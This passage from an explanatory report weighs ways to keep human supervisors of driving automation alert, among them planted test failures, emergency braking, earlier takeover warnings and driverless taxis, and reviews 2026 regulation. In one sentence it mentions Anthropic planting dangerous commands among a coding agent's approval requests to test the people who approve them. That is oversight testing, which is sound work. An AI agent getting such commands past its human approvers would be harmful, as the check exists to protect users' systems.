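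The case for practice is stronger when supervisors would otherwise get hardly any. The UK's Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2023) cites the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. Part of the airport's landing guidance was out of service, and the crew flew a manual approach too low and too slowly. The aircraft hit a sea wall, and three people died. The airline had encouraged its pilots to use automation rather than fly by hand. But the crew also misunderstood how the automation worked, so more manual flying might not have prevented the crash.

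Carmakers can also keep drivers practising by having the automation share the steering with them. The NTSB cites a 2024 study of systems that let the driver adjust the steering with little force. These systems hold the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more involved because they can feel the imperfection. The approach resembles Dell'Acqua's weaker AI for recruiters, but the imperfection is small and the driver is already correcting it. It doesn't help with hands-free systems because the driver's hands must be on the wheel.

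### Planted test failures

To make rare threats seem more common, airports use software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real passengers' bags. A screener who flags one learns immediately that it was a test, and one who misses it also gets a message. The tests show managers who is missing threats and give screeners practice with objects they might otherwise never see.

Signal detection theory predicts a large gain from planted images. The searcher with a d′ of 2.56 described earlier would catch about 30% of targets if 1% of bags contained one and misses and false alarms were equally bad. If planted images raised the share to 10%, the same searcher would do best to report targets on weaker evidence, and would then catch about 66% of them. False alarms would also rise, from about 0.1% of harmless bags to 1.6%.

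Experiments support the direction of this effect. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage X-rays in which weapons were rare. Encouraging the volunteers to be more careful did little. But short bursts of practice with many weapons and full feedback made them readier to report a weapon, and this lasted through long stretches with few weapons and no feedback. They had not become better at telling weapons from harmless objects, so they caught more weapons but also raised more false alarms. A driver with the same shift in readiness would take over more often without needing to, which usually does little harm.

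Planted failures suit baggage screening because the threat is fictional and the software can remove it. The same is true of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted among its coding agent's approval requests, as long as the software intercepts any command a tester approves. But making a car drift towards a lorry as a test creates a real danger, and the people in the lorry have not agreed to take part.

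The earlier invented figures illustrate an awkward trade-off. A poorly watched car that fails once in 10,000 miles has an average of 0.2 accidents over that distance, because its driver misses 20% of failures. If the manufacturer staged nine more failures and the driver became as alert as the driver of a car that fails ten times, the driver would miss only 1% of them and the average would fall to 0.1. Accidents would halve, but the manufacturer would have deliberately caused nine-tenths of the remaining ones.

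A car could make staged failures less dangerous by correcting them itself if the driver didn't respond. But drivers might then learn that the car always corrects failures and wait for it to correct a real one. Staging failures in a simulator avoids both problems, though people know they are being tested. A car could also ask drivers to respond to harmless prompts on a screen, but that would test their attention to the screen rather than the road.

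### Emergency braking and lower speeds

Automatic emergency braking doesn't need an attentive supervisor, and it has the best crash evidence of any measure here. In a 2017 analysis of police-reported crashes, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than similar cars without them. Such crashes with injuries were 56% less frequent. The remaining crashes were therefore about 12% less likely to injure someone, although that difference is too small to be sure of. These cars were mostly driven manually, so the figures may not apply exactly to supervised automation.

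Braking from motorway speed is harder because the car has to recognise the obstacle from much further away. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's combined radar and camera system detected the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger braking. The forward camera didn't detect a threat. So emergency braking can fail at the same moment as the automation it is meant to back up, particularly if both rely on the same sensors.

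A US standard will require automatic emergency braking on most new cars from September 2029. The system must keep a car travelling at up to 62 mph from hitting a stationary car, including at night, and must activate at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In the crash data the NTSB cites, the risk of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. But the standard doesn't specify how much a car must slow down when it is travelling faster than 62 mph, so a manufacturer could comply with much weaker braking.

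Lower speeds reduce harm even when neither the car nor the driver brakes, and they help more when the driver brakes late. In the earlier example, a driver travelling at 30 m/s who brakes two seconds after an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead hits it at 18 m/s. At 27 m/s, the same driver hits it at 9 m/s, so a 10% cut in travelling speed halves the impact speed. If the driver never brakes and hits a similar stationary car, the same cut lowers the occupant's risk of death on Wang's curve from 2.3% to 1.3%.

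*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, has approved a lower limit on how far Tesla's system in Europe can exceed the speed limit. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the highest speed allowed would drop from 150 to 110 km/h, and the car's kinetic energy at that speed would be 46% lower. In the US, Ford's BlueCruise allows up to 113 mph with the driver's hands on the wheel, and lets drivers switch off emergency braking while the automation is on. The NTSB has asked Ford to keep emergency braking on and restrict speeding.

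Drivers might respond to milder crashes by watching even less. In the smooth version of the attention model, halving the driver's loss in each accident doubles the miss probability, which cancels the benefit. This assumes that drivers know how much their braking system protects them, and few do. Cicchino also found that emergency braking reduced crashes overall, whatever drivers did in response.

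### Earlier warnings and automatic stops

With an early takeover request, drivers don't have to notice a failure on their own. To be useful, the request has to give them the seven to ten seconds they seem to need to take over well.

A fatal crash in China in March 2025 shows that a warning can come too late even for a driver who responds quickly. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h on a motorway when it approached roadworks. According to Xiaomi, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. Within another few seconds, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three people died.

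Earlier takeover requests are based on weaker evidence of a problem, so more of them are false alarms. Drivers who receive many unnecessary requests may start to ignore them. The system also can't issue an early request if it doesn't detect that it is failing, as in many of the Level 2 crashes described earlier.

If the driver doesn't respond at all, the car can try to stop safely. PACTS recommends that a self-driving car slow gradually, move to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights when its sensors show that the driver is not ready to take over. It offers no trial data on how many injuries this would prevent, but an unconscious driver would clearly benefit.

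Many Level 2 cars can't change lanes automatically in an emergency, so they slow down or stop in the lane they are in. Both Fords in the 2024 crashes hit cars that had stopped in a motorway lane, and a car that stops automatically could be hit in the same way. Mueller and colleagues note that some cars also call the emergency services to limit how long they stay in the lane.

Automatic stopping can also come too late. In the Autopilot study, the first two stages of alerts lasted up to about 25 seconds before the car began its final warnings and slowed down. At 30 m/s, a car travels 750 metres in that time without any response from the driver. A driver who looks away for five seconds can miss a failure without ever triggering the stop.

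### Driverless taxis

A Level 4 car needs no supervisor in the vehicle. Google chose this approach after its early trial with commuters. When nobody can step in, the miss probability is effectively 1, so the company has to make dangerous failures very rare or ensure that the car can stop safely after one.

Waymo's results suggest that this can work. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 91%. Waymo collected and analyzed the data itself, but it must report crashes to NHTSA, and the difference is too large to explain by small errors in the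 human estimates.

A whole fleet of driverless cars can also share a fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its taxis illegally passed stopped school buses. A company can correct such a fault in every car at once, but until it does, each car may repeat it.

None of this shows that supervised cars are safe. Waymo's cars have several kinds of sensor and operate only in areas the company has prepared, while a Level 2 car may have only cameras and go almost anywhere. Waymo's figures also don't measure how well people supervise. If a Level 2 car failed dangerously ten times as often as a driverless one, and its driver missed 28% of the failures, the share missed in Volvo's track experiments, the supervised car would have 2.8 times as many accidents.

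The results weaken one argument for keeping a supervisor, that a car must be safer with a person ready to intervene. A supervisor makes a car safer only if they catch more failures than they cause through mistaken takeovers, and a manufacturer that relies on the supervisor may release a car that fails too often to drive without one.

### Rules and ratings in late 2026

The US standard for emergency braking has stronger support from crash data than the other main rules, although most of that data comes from less demanding conditions than the standard covers. Rules on driver monitoring are based mainly on studies of glances and alerts, and researchers have not yet shown how much these rules reduce crashes.

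The largest US intervention on driver monitoring is Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes the problem to a mismatch between weak checks on drivers and a system that gave them a lot of confidence. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards* lists the changes, including more prominent alerts, extra checks away from motorways, and eventual suspension for drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. By January 2026, 98.8% of the 2.03 million recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this figure doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road.

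Within months, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy worked, after 20 crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla had also said that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. The 20 crashes show that the update didn't solve the problem completely, but determining whether crashes became rarer would require the miles driven before and after it.

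The US has no performance standard for monitoring Level 2 drivers, though the NTSB has asked NHTSA to require one. IIHS instead tries to press manufacturers through ratings. It checks whether a car detects a driver looking away or holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. In its first round, in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Consumer Reports, which runs its own ratings, disagreed with IIHS about some of the same cars. Neither organisation has shown that drivers of higher-rated systems crash less.

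China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 cars in September 2025, six months after the Xiaomi crash. The draft would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, and the ministry planned to apply it to new models from January 2027. Monitoring both can catch a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone. But drivers may heed warnings about their hands and gaze and still fail to intervene when needed, as in Volvo's experiments.

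Since July 2026, every new car in Europe has had to warn distracted drivers, whether or not it has automation. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, drivers remain responsible and "shall permanently monitor" the road and the system. The attention studies give little reason to expect people to fulfil this legal duty without help.

The regulation is also becoming more permissive. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, describes changes that a UN working party endorsed in January. Cars could start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, though drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel except on motorways. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring that came with the changes but worried that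 the systems would become too much like self-driving ones. If drivers have less to do, better monitoring may only offset the extra inattention.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving for the Netherlands in April 2026, after 18 months of tests. The RDW says that "proper use" of the system improves road safety, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. That claim does not cover improper use, which is the main worry about supervised automation.

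In November, the RDW also approved stricter monitoring for the system, as UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports. The car will warn distracted drivers earlier and require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. In the US, Tesla has relaxed its reminders. Comparing drivers in the two places could show what stricter monitoring achieves, but the RDW says the European and US versions of the software are not comparable, so other differences would complicate the result.

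Ten other countries have recognised the Dutch approval. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote on 15 December on whether to extend it to the whole EU.
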